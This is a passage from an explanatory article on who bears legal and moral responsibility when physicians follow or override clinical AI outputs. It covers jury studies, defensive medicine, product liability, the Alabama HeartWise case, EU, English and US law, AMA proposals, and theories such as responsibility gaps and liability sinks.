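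Courts also need error rates from the hospital where the decision was made, because the false discovery rate depends on how common the condition is there. If the condition was more or less common where the developer tested the AI, the developer's figure could make an override look more reckless or more sensible than it was.

Nobody knows whether the mock jurors reasoned about the rates. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that mentioning a machine's errors may make people more forgiving of human ones. Researchers could test this by telling people that the AI's false discovery rate is 2 per cent. People should blame the radiologist more than when they hear no rate if they weigh the figure, but less if any mention of error makes them forgiving.

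### From vignettes to verdicts

These results come from short written cases and could differ in a trial, where jurors hear experts from both sides, see the scan and discuss the case together. In the experiments without AI, 56 and 65 per cent of people sided with the patient, yet physicians win most of the US malpractice cases that reach a verdict. The absolute percentages therefore poorly predict what juries will do.

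The differences between versions are more informative, but a trial could enlarge or reduce them. If 12-person juries were drawn at random from a population in which 56.3 per cent favoured the patient, as in the no-AI version, about 56 per cent of juries would start with a majority for the patient. If 72.9 per cent favoured the patient, as they did after a rejected flag, about 92 per cent of juries would. Juries often reach the verdict their initial majority favoured, so a modest shift in individual opinion could produce a large shift in verdicts. But an expert who explains why competent radiologists reject many flags might remove the effect, as the error rate did in the brain bleed case.

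Most claims never reach a jury, but Tobia and colleagues argue that the experiments still matter because lawyers settle claims according to what they expect a jury to do. There is less evidence for England and Germany, where judges decide. The German physicians judged treatment advice, and neither experiment by Bernstein and colleagues tested judges or medical experts. A rejected flag will probably count against an American radiologist, but nobody can yet say by how much.

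### Defensive medicine

*Defensive medicine* is care that a physician gives mainly to avoid being sued. If juries punish physicians for rejecting a correct AI flag, the simplest protection is to agree with the AI. Physicians can also order another test to avoid contradicting it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree because the consequences of disagreeing wrongly are serious. The resulting follow-up tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and everyone pays for them.

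This can harm patients by lowering the physician's treatment threshold. For the woman with chest pain, the threshold for an anticoagulant was 10 per cent, because its benefit was nine times its harm. Count that harm as 1 unit, and suppose the physician fears a lawsuit so much that she adds 10 units to the harm of missing a flagged clot. Her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent, and she starts treating patients whose risk of a clot is 7 per cent. Of every 100 such patients, 7 gain 9 units each and 93 lose 1 unit each. The net loss is 30 units, so treatment leaves these patients worse off on average, even though it makes the physician safer from lawsuits.

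Some of the extra tests will be worthwhile. If a flagged patient still has a 10 per cent chance of a brain bleed after the radiologist reads the scan as negative, another look is sensible even if fear of a lawsuit prompted it. The harm comes from tests and treatments that physicians order when the remaining risk is too low to justify them.

Physicians outside radiology have the same worry. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study on psychiatry, participants feared legal risk when their assessment differed from the AI's. One gave the example of a suicide-risk tool that flags a patient whom the psychiatrist then interviews. Admitting every flagged patient to hospital would reduce the psychiatrist's legal risk but confine some people who were in no danger.

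### What a record of reasons should contain

A physician who overrides a program can protect herself, without changing the patient's care, by recording her reasons at the time. NHS Resolution advises organisations to keep an audit trail of how clinicians considered AI outputs, why they followed or overrode them, and which version of the tool they used. *Augmentation or erosion?* supports Sokol's advice that the reasons should include more than the fact that the system produced the output. A physician therefore can't justify giving a treatment just by noting that the program flagged it, or withholding one just by noting that she disagreed with the program.

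For the patient with a 46 per cent estimate and an old scan, a record might read:

> 14:10. Before opening the program's output, I saw a shadow in the right lung, probably old, and put the chance of a clot at 10 per cent. 14:14. The program (version 3.2) flags the same shadow and estimates a 46 per cent chance of a clot. It did not have her earlier scans. 14:20. Her scan from two years ago shows the same shadow at the same size. I now put the chance at about 3 per cent, below the 10 per cent threshold for an anticoagulant, so I am not giving one. A second radiologist has compared the scans and agrees. 14:35. I told her that my estimate differs from the program's, and why. She will come back at once if her breathing gets worse, and I will phone her tomorrow.

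The first entry is evidence that the physician formed her own opinion before seeing the machine's output, which may be what the mock jurors valued in the double reading. This evidence is more convincing if the software records the time. The second entry preserves what she saw, because a later version of the program might give the same scan a different score. The third gives a reason that another physician can check and compares the remaining risk with the threshold for treatment. The last records the precautions she took in case she was wrong.

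A physician who records her reasons for overriding an AI flag also creates proof that she saw it, so the record will hurt her if her reasons were poor. No experiment has yet tested whether written reasons change how jurors judge an override.

Hospitals should ask physicians for their reasons both when they follow a program and when they override it. If only overrides require a note, a busy physician can save several minutes by agreeing, which adds to the legal pressure to follow the program. A line or two is enough when the physician's reading matches the program's output, as it did for most scans in the pulmonary embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues.

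## When do developers and hospitals share the liability?

A physician can use a program carefully and still harm a patient because the developer designed it badly or the hospital installed it without testing it. The patient can then also sue the developer under *product liability*, the law on harm caused by defective products, and the hospital for its own negligence. A contract between the developer and the hospital may determine which of them finally pays.

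### Proving that a program is defective

Under strict product liability, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the developer was careless. A wrong output alone doesn't prove a defect. The program that analysed the scan of the woman with chest pain finds 90 of every 100 clots, so it misses 10 even when it works as the developer promised.

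Suppose the program finds only 70 of every 100 clots on this hospital's scanner, because the developer never tested it on that model. It now misses 30 clots instead of 10. If a program that worked as promised would have found all the clots that this one finds, then 20 of the 30 misses are due to the shortfall. A patient whose clot the program missed can say that the shortfall probably caused the miss, since the chance is 20 in 30, or 67 per cent. In general,

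share of misses due to the shortfall = (promised − actual) / (100 − actual)

where both figures are sensitivities in per cent. If the actual sensitivity is 85 per cent, the share is 5 in 15, or 33 per cent. A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities could then reject her claim even though the developer's figure was wrong. The share exceeds one half only if the actual sensitivity is below 80 per cent. She would also have to show that treatment would have prevented the harm.

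To make this argument, she needs the program's sensitivity on that scanner, which the hospital and the developer may never have measured. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted in Medical Brief, expects patients to struggle to get information about how a product works and to prove that it caused a bad outcome. He adds that it may be hard to propose a reasonable alternative design, which many US states require in a claim about a product's design. For a neural network, that could mean showing that different training data would have produced a safer program.

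### The hospital's own negligence

A hospital can be liable for a physician's negligence because it employs her, which lawyers call *vicarious liability*. It can also be liable for its own mistakes in choosing, installing or monitoring a program, even if every physician acted reasonably.

In the clinic described earlier, a score of 80 per cent meant a 46 per cent chance of a clot. Suppose a physician there trusts the score and gives a clot-dissolving drug, for which the threshold is a 50 per cent chance of a clot, and the patient bleeds. If the developer's instructions gave the base rate for which the score was calibrated, the clinic could have corrected the score from its own records, and the patient has a good argument against the clinic. If the instructions left out the base rate, the patient has a stronger argument against the developer. If the physician ignored an old scan that showed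 the same shadow, the patient can also blame the physician.

A governance framework for AI agents that perform clinical tasks, published by the AMA on 13 October 2026, divides responsibility in a similar way. According to Kallur in the *National Law Review*, it assigns accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework is not binding, but it is practical for cases like this one because the three parties know different things. The developer knows which patients' data it used to build the program, the hospital knows its own base rates, and the physician knows the patient.

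In *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, a commentary from the law firm Marks & Clerk, Phillips (2026) accepts that doctors may not be able to assess a tool's safety themselves, but argues that someone in the hospital's procurement team surely owes patients and doctors a duty to assess, understand and keep monitoring the tool. This duty matters because the hospital's checks may be the only ones a tool has to pass. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post from a technology company, notes that this was true of the Epic sepsis model, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not cleared.

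### Contracts that shift the cost

An *indemnity clause* is a contract term in which one party promises to cover another party's losses. Suppose a court orders a developer to pay a patient $600,000 and a hospital to pay her $400,000. If the hospital agreed to indemnify the developer when it bought the program, the hospital ends up paying the whole $1 million.

The patient never signed that contract, so the clause doesn't stop her from suing the developer. But the clause removes much of the developer's financial reason to prevent errors and places the cost on a hospital that usually can't change the program. Cohen warns that such agreements, and defendants who blame one another, can complicate a patient's lawsuit.

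A contract that divides tasks between the developer and the physician can also affect the patient's own claim, as happened in Alabama.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and he wanted to know whether he had inherited it. The clinic used a screening program from a company, HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software compared them with built-in protocols and labelled each result normal or abnormal. The report described his heart ultrasound as normal. According to one of the clinic's two physicians, nobody interpreted the actual ultrasound images before Sampson died. A nurse practitioner reviewed the report with him and, his mother testified, essentially told him he was healthy. He died in October of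 an abnormal heart rhythm caused by an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two physicians. HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, whose results a doctor interprets. The Alabama Supreme Court gave several grounds for rejecting the negligence claim against HeartWise in the opinion reproduced in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, though Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that HeartWise escaped liability because of its licence, which did leave final medical decisions to doctors.

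The court began with the licence, under which HeartWise had to provide the software, enter the measurements correctly and return the report, while the physicians had to interpret it and make the diagnosis. The court accepted that a material mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, so HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for having accurate protocols. The widow's complaint alleged neither kind of error. It alleged failures to interpret tests, diagnose the disease and refer Sampson to a cardiologist, which were the physicians' tasks.

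She also had no evidence that HeartWise had made an error. Her own cardiologist testified that the program was meant for people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have used it on a 29-year-old man. He said he was not criticising HeartWise. She argued on appeal that the company had designed the program negligently, but she had not alleged this in her complaint, and her experts had not said it. The court also held that the errors she described were errors of medical care. A state medical liability statute governs such errors, and she had conceded that it did not apply to HeartWise.

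The ruling therefore protects developers less than the short version suggests. The case would be different if a patient alleged that a program's protocols were wrong and had an expert who could show it. HeartWise also remained a defendant, because the court revived a claim that its advertising had misled Sampson about what the program could detect. The court found enough evidence that he had relied on the company's website, but did not decide whether the advertising was false. A developer whose licence leaves diagnosis to physicians still takes a risk if it tells the public that its program will detect their diseases.

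The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the physicians, but on procedural grounds. The trial judge had dismissed those claims even though neither the clinic nor the physicians had asked him to. The court did not decide whether a physician has to question a program's "normal" result.

The argument that "the physician decides" can also protect developers in other ways. Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, which most US states apply to drugs and many medical devices, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn patients by warning the physician, who then advises them. A developer could argue that it met this duty by giving the program's error rates in the manual, even if the physician never saw them. It can also argue that the physician would have made the same decision without the program. If she noted a 5 per cent chance of a clot before seeing the program's negative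 result, the patient will struggle to prove that the program changed her decision.

### Three legal systems

The treatment of standalone software, meaning a program that a hospital buys separately from any machine, differs between legal systems.

| | European Union | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is standalone software a product? | Yes, under a directive due in national law on 9 December 2026 | Probably not | It depends on the state and the court |
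| Must the patient prove that the developer was careless? | No | Yes | It depends on the type of claim |
| Special help with proof | Disclosure orders and presumptions in the patient's favour | None | None specific to AI |

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces one from 1985 and expressly covers software, including AI. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A program that a hospital installed in 2025 generally stays under the old rules, though a substantial modification can bring it under the new ones.

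Article 9 allows a court to order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets, once a patient has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. If the developer doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

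Another presumption may help patients more when a program is opaque. If proof is excessively difficult because of technical or scientific complexity, and the patient shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The patient whose clot a program missed could argue that the shortfall in sensitivity was a likely cause without explaining what happened inside the network. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence.

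The physician's role protects a developer less under this Directive than it did in Alabama. Under Article 13, if a defect and another person's mistake both contributed to the harm, the mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. So if a defective program misses a clot and a careless radiologist misses it too, the patient can claim full compensation from the developer, who may then seek a share from the radiologist or the hospital. A contract also cannot limit the developer's liability to the patient.

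The Directive doesn't cover a hospital's or physician's negligence, which remains a matter for national law. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

In England and Wales, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it probably doesn't cover standalone software. According to Phillips, Medical Protection, a mutual organisation that defends doctors against claims, called this a gap in the law in a June 2026 paper and contrasted it with the EU's reform. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, took a similar view in its consultation draft on AI harms. It said the Act applies to AI that is part of a physical product, but generally not to other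 AI. By that reasoning, a patient might have a strict liability claim over clot-detection software built into a scanner, but not over the same software if the hospital bought it separately. The Law Commission plans to review this area.

A patient harmed by standalone software must therefore usually prove negligence. Phillips sees an advantage in this, because a court can examine everyone's conduct and blame both a hospital that deployed a tool carelessly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its effectiveness. The disadvantage is that courts have decided almost no cases on medical AI, so neither hospitals nor developers know what standard they will have to meet. She suggests that guidance from professional bodies could help clarify the standard, because courts consider such guidance when they decide what a reasonable doctor or hospital would do.

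In the United States, injury claims mostly fall under state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who studies algorithms in society, told Axios that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. That may be the general trend, but courts have still decided too few medical injury cases to confirm it for clinical AI.

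In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full premarket approval by the FDA blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the developer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Patients can usually still sue over devices cleared this way.

State legislatures are adding legal duties. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) cites a count of 115 AI measures that 30 states passed this year, though many have nothing to do with medicine. One California law requires health facilities to ensure clinicians keep their independent judgement when using clinical AI. A patient might use such a law to argue that a hospital was negligent if it punished physicians for overriding a program or gave them no time to check it. The Trump administration has urged Congress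 to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome. KFF thinks a broad override is less likely now that Democrats will control Congress from January, and some incoming Democrats want to clarify when technology companies are liable for harmful outputs.

### Rules that assume a physician who can check

Safety regulation also depends on the idea that the physician decides. A 2016 US statute exempts some software that advises clinicians from FDA regulation. One condition is that a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so the FDA regulates the clot-detection program as a medical device. A language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests a treatment might qualify if it shows its sources and reasoning.

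The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. It said it generally would not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency recommends that developers explain the software's logic in plain language, describe the data behind it and report how well it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data. This information is useful for judging uncertainty, but the statute does not require a confidence score or evidence that one is calibrated.

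A physician may also lack the time to use the information. If she receives 60 recommendations a day, checking them at five minutes each takes five hours. When she can't do that, she relies on the software more than the exemption assumes. Even if she reads every study that a language model cites, she may not notice that it left out a relevant one.

The exemption also gives developers a reason to describe their software as advice that physicians will check. That description can help them in court, where they can argue, as HeartWise did, that the physician was responsible for interpreting the output. The patient is then left without an FDA review of the software or an easy claim against its developer. The Minnesota Medical Association's *AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) says that the United States has no national policy on AI that falls outside the definition of a device,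 and that the other federal agencies involved have too little authority to ensure it is developed and used properly. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework, but such a framework would not cover software outside the agency's authority.

The EU's AI Act treats human oversight as an extra requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exempt them. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to certify it. Article 13 requires the developer to tell users how accurate the system is, by what measures, and what circumstances could make it less accurate. Where appropriate, the developer must also report how the system performs for particular groups of patients. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, remain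 aware of automation bias, and override the system.

Article 13 would help a physician more than the American test, especially if her patient belongs to a group for which the program works badly. But it doesn't specifically require calibration, so a developer might report the program's accuracy only as an AUROC, which measures ranking. Article 14 can require a design that makes checking possible, but the trials with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggest that physicians who know about automation bias still follow wrong advice.

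According to Cognizant's summary, Article 26 of the Act also requires hospitals to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and monitor the system. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, but a patient normally has three years to sue under the new Product Liability Directive. A hospital that deletes its logs after seven months could therefore destroy the best evidence of what the physician saw.

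These duties do not yet apply to the makers or users of AI medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 would apply them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028.

### What physicians' organisations want

The AMA and Medical Protection both want to move some liability away from physicians. In its paper, Medical Protection warns that a clinician risks a negligence claim if she rejects good AI advice and becomes the obvious target if she follows bad advice. It calls for changes to the law to protect clinicians whose decisions AI has influenced.

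In late October, the AMA published an issue brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the association argues physicians should not have to be the barrier between AI and harm to patients, because much of the technology's development and use is outside their control.

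The AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, went further on 9 November. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the association will seek laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation. When a defective product harms a patient, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the physician. Bettelheim adds that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. It wants any hospital, insurer or vendor that requires physicians to use a particular product to be responsible if the product's errors harm someone.

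The disclosure proposal addresses the problem of proof, because a patient can't show that a program fell short of its promised sensitivity if the developer never published a figure. AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* also calls for labels that disclose an algorithm's level of confidence in its outputs. But without evidence that the stated confidence is well calibrated, such a label could mislead a physician more than no label at all.

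Mock jurors tend to blame radiologists who reject a correct flag. The proposed protection for physicians who decline AI advice would counter that tendency, but it could leave some patients with nobody to sue. Suppose a program correctly flags a clot and the physician dismisses the flag without looking at the scan. The patient has no claim against the developer, because the program was right. If the law also protects the physician because she declined the program's advice, nobody compensates the patient for an obviously careless decision.

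A narrower law could avoid this by establishing that rejecting an AI recommendation is not in itself evidence of negligence, while still requiring the physician to meet the ordinary standard of care. A radiologist would keep her defence if she had examined the scan and had reasons for her reading, but not if she had never looked at it.

The same gap can appear when a physician follows wrong advice. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. If a program finds 90 of every 100 clots, as promised, the ten patients whose clots it misses may have no product claim. A law that protected every physician who used the program as intended would also leave those patients without a negligence claim, even if a competent physician would have noticed the clot. The size of this gap would depend on how legislators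 write the law, especially on whether "as intended" includes checking the output.

### Objections from developers and hospitals

The AMA represents physicians, and Medical Protection helps pay claims against them, so both have an interest in making others pay. Those others also have objections to paying.

Developers can point out that they don't control how a hospital uses their software. In the Alabama case, the widow's own expert blamed the clinic for screening a man who was too young for the program. A developer also can't examine the patient or look up an old scan. HeartWise's comparison with an X-ray is weaker, because an X-ray film leaves all the interpretation to the physician, while HeartWise's report had already labelled the results normal. A label like that can discourage a physician from looking further.

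Strict liability could also make developers more cautious than patients would want. A company that must pay for injuries might withdraw a program that misses some clots but still finds more than tired radiologists do at night. In the EU, the defence for undiscoverable defects and the rule that a product need only be as safe as people are entitled to expect reduce this risk. AdvaMed, which represents American device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It also opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk, Bettelheim reports. But monitoring is how a hospital or patient would learn that a program's sensitivity had fallen from 90 to 70 per cent.

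A hospital can monitor an AI tool without understanding how it works. It can count, for example, how many flagged patients turned out to have a clot, and only the hospital has all those records. So hospitals are only partly convincing when they argue, as they generally do, that developers should monitor performance because flaws in a "black box" are hard to find. Small hospitals have a better reason to rely on developers, since they may see too few cases to measure an error rate reliably. A developer that pooled results from many hospitals could detect a problem much sooner.

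### The patient's interest in a clear defendant

Dividing liability according to fault can be bad for the patient even when it is fair to the defendants. She has to find out which of them made the mistake, pay experts on both medicine and software, and respond to each defendant's claim that another was to blame. Phillips adds that patients have no choice about whether a hospital uses an AI tool, and that the tool's provider may be abroad or insolvent.

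Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and finds the developer 50 per cent responsible, the hospital 30 per cent and the physician 20 per cent. The developer then goes bankrupt and pays nothing. Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share, so the patient receives $500,000. Under *joint and several liability*, she can collect the full amount from the hospital, which bears the loss if it can't recover the developer's share. US states apply different rules. The AMA's proposal for compulsory insurance would help under either rule if the policy still paid out after a bankruptcy.

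If the hospital had to pay first and then try to recover the money from the developer, the patient would have a defendant that she can identify and that is usually insured. Patients in English NHS hospitals already have something close to this, because the hospital trust normally answers for the negligence of the doctors it employs. But they still have to prove that someone was negligent, which is hard when the only mistake was inside a program that English law doesn't treat as a product.

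## Is it fair to hold the physician responsible?

The law sometimes makes people pay for harm that was not their fault, as when a hospital owes compensation for a mistake by one of its physicians. But it is unfair to blame someone for what she could not have helped. Whether a physician deserves blame therefore does not depend on whether anyone sues her, or on whether she is the easiest person to sue.

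### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person for a harm. She must have had *control*, meaning that she was free to choose and had a reasonable alternative, and *knowledge* of the facts that mattered. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) states both conditions in roughly this form. Ignorance excuses a person only if she could not reasonably have avoided it. A physician who gives penicillin to an allergic patient without opening his notes is to blame even though she didn't know about the allergy.

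A physician can also know about a risk but have no control over it. One family doctor in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that a program that predicts suicide is of little use to a doctor who has no counsellor to offer the patient.

Suppose three physicians each send home a patient who has a pulmonary embolism and who returns seriously ill.

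One of them followed a well-calibrated score that put the risk at 4 per cent, below the 10 per cent threshold for an anticoagulant, and nothing in the patient's history suggested otherwise. The physician had control and knew everything anyone could have known at the time. Treating everyone with this score would do more harm than good, so it would be unfair to blame her for the 4 in every 100 cases where sending the patient home turns out badly.

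Another physician overrode an equally well-calibrated score on a hunch. The program put the risk at 46 per cent, but she felt sure that the pain was muscular, though she could not say why. The risk was far above the threshold, and she had no evidence that her hunches were reliable enough to justify overriding the score. She is to blame for taking the risk, and would be equally to blame if the patient had been healthy, as more than half of such patients are. When the patient is healthy, nobody complains, and she may come to trust her hunches more. A hospital that never showed her how her past overrides turned out shares some of the blame.

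The last physician had forty seconds to review each output, or 90 outputs an hour, although a proper check takes about five minutes. The program missed a clot that a longer look would have revealed, and she approved the result. She formally had full control because she could reject any output, but she had no time to find out which ones to reject. A US government brief from AHRQ, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that people rely too much on automation particularly when they are short of time or have a heavy workload. Physicians in *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* also worried about pressure to be productive. One of them described a safeguard in which an assistant and a senior physician both review the findings, but this helps only if the senior physician has enough time to check them properly.

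She isn't completely excused. She can spend longer on a scan that looks odd, and she can tell the hospital that the pace is unsafe. If she has done both, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the pace.

### A gap, a crumple zone and a sink

Matthias argues that with some machines nobody meets the two conditions. Normally the operator answers for a machine that works as its manual describes, because an operator who knows what the machine will do can control it. The manufacturer answers for a machine that doesn't work as described. But the programmer of a neural network can't tell what it has learned by inspecting it, and a network that keeps learning in use may start to behave in ways that no manual describes. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer then has enough control to deserve blame, which Matthias calls a *responsibility gap*.

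One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, so he doesn't blame them when it classes a healthy person as ill. He also rejects having an expert check each diagnosis, because the program is meant for places that have no such expert. His argument therefore doesn't apply directly to a physician who has a score and time to think about it. He also thinks people can't supervise a machine that works too fast for them to control, so his argument fits the physician with forty seconds better.

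Matthias asks for too much when he denies that statistics can close the responsibility gap. He argues that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. But a surgeon who knows that an operation kills 2 per cent of patients can't guarantee that the next one will survive, and she is still responsible for deciding to operate at that risk. A physician with a calibrated score has the same kind of knowledge. If a patient with a 4 per cent risk has a clot, there may be nobody to blame, but somebody accepted that risk and can explain why.

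Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a different problem, in which people blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, newspapers blamed operators who had shut off cooling pumps, although the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, American news reports concentrated on the pilots, even though ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, a problem Airbus already knew about. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the focus on them drew attention away from designers, managers and regulators.

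Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s because of a software error. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of the malfunction except patients' reports of pain, and investigators traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of it. A physician who sees an AI output and can override it is more like the pilots than the technicians. Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate her idea, so they don't show how often operators take the blame unfairly.

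Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that a clinician may be held legally liable for a recommendation that she had no part in forming and can't fully understand. She would absorb the liability as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. In their example, a system recommends insulin, and the physician doesn't know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. If the patient is harmed, his lawyers will still prefer to sue her, because her negligence is easier to prove than a software defect and her employer can pay. Lawton and colleagues had funding from Medical Protection, which has an interest in this conclusion.

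| | Responsibility gap | Moral crumple zone | Liability sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had control | Nobody had enough | Several people, many of them out of sight | Mainly developers and hospitals |
| Who bears the consequences | Nobody fairly can | The nearest operator | The physician and her employer |
| Kind of responsibility | Moral and legal | Mainly public blame | Mainly legal liability |

These differences matter when someone proposes shifting blame from physicians to developers. If nobody had enough control, as Matthias argues, the shift only moves the injustice to someone else, but if Elish is right, it assigns some of the blame to people who deserve it. Her account fits most clinical AI better, because people usually made identifiable choices, such as picking the training data, buying the program without testing it on local patients or allowing forty seconds for each output.

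### Tools that physicians did not build

Physicians already answer for tools they didn't build. Many electrocardiogram machines print a suggested diagnosis, and a cardiologist is responsible for how she uses it even if she can't inspect the software. Lawton and colleagues accept this comparison for AI that informs a decision instead of recommending one. Their insulin system could predict the patient's blood results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and leave the physician and patient to discuss the predictions. They think clinicians would then be more comfortable accepting liability, because clinicians would understand and control the decision.

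The comparison with older tools is weaker when a physician can't tell that the tool has failed. In *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations*, the Society of General Internal Medicine rejects the assumption that physicians will notice when generative AI performs badly. It says physicians shouldn't have to question such a tool, just as pilots shouldn't have to question their GPS. But pilots do sometimes have to question their instruments, as on Flight 447, when the sensors froze. It is fair to expect the same of physicians if someone has told them how the tool fails and what the failure looks like.

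Physicians' organisations also want their members to keep control. Advisory Board (2026) quotes John Whyte of the AMA as saying that "physicians have to be in the loop". If physicians insist on making the final decision, they have to answer for how they make it, but they can reasonably demand the time and information to make it well.

Other people can share responsibility without reducing the physician's. Blame, unlike a damages award, isn't a fixed sum to be divided. Suppose a developer conceals that its program misses clots on one type of scanner, and a physician ignores obvious symptoms because the program found nothing. Each is to blame for their own conduct, and neither is less to blame because of the other. In practice, when dozens of people have worked on a product, it is hard to find the ones whose choices mattered. Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, calls this the "problem of many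 hands".

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that it matters whom people blame even when the employer compensates the patient, because a lawsuit still harms the clinician professionally and personally. It adds that developers who escape liability have no incentive to improve a system beyond what profit requires. Lawton and colleagues describe clinicians who developed depression or anxiety after an incident that harmed a patient. Learning from the incident often helps clinicians, but if nobody can explain an AI's error, they may learn only not to use the AI.

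### The "superhuman" standard

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argue in *JAMA Health Forum* that hospitals expect physicians to know exactly when to trust AI. They write that this places "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" (quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025). Physicians are supposed to use AI to reduce errors, but they are responsible both for relying on it when it is wrong and for rejecting it when it is right.

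No physician could meet this standard. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a physician working alone is right in 80. To accept all 90 right answers and reject all 10 wrong ones, she would have to recognise the right answer every time, and then she wouldn't need the AI.

The law requires only reasonable care. The impossible standard comes mostly from hindsight, because after a patient is harmed everyone can see whether the physician should have followed the AI. Patil and colleagues cite research in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable than healthcare organisations, AI vendors or regulators. That research is better evidence for Elish's account than a few famous accidents are.

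Their article is an opinion piece, and no one has tested its remedies together. It recommends that hospitals provide checklists and simulation training, track how AI-assisted decisions turn out, and share the results with physicians. Tracking outcomes is the most promising of these because it gives physicians the knowledge that the standard assumes they have. A checklist could make matters worse for a physician who has only forty seconds.

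### What calibration changes

Better-calibrated confidence makes it reasonable for a physician to defer to a program, so she deserves less blame if the program is wrong about a patient. But because it also gives her knowledge to act on, she deserves more blame if she ignores the confidence score without a good reason.

Suppose two programs each give a patient a 5 per cent risk of a clot, and both patients go home untreated. The first program is calibrated, but 20 per cent of the patients to whom the second gives that figure have a clot, so the second patient should have had an anticoagulant. If the hospital had warned the physician about this error, she is to blame for relying on the figure. If nobody had checked the program, the people who gave her an untested number are to blame.

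Calibration can also give some control back to the physician who has forty seconds per output. Suppose that of her 90 outputs an hour, 80 have a calibrated confidence of 99 per cent and ten have a calibrated confidence of 70 per cent. She should expect 0.8 errors among the 80 and three among the ten. If she spends 10 seconds on each of the 80, she has 4 minutes and 40 seconds for each of the other ten, which contain nearly four-fifths of the expected errors. It is then fairer to hold her responsible for errors among the ten than for the rare error among the 80. If the confidence is badly calibrated, she may spend those minutes on the wrong scans.

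Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't excuse a physician who ignores a patient's fear of bleeding or an old scan that the program never had.

Better programs may also raise expectations of physicians who don't use them. But *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* notes that the NHS has identified 29 compliance steps for introducing AI. No physician can complete those alone, so she isn't to blame for not using a program her hospital never installed.

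### What patients and clinicians expect

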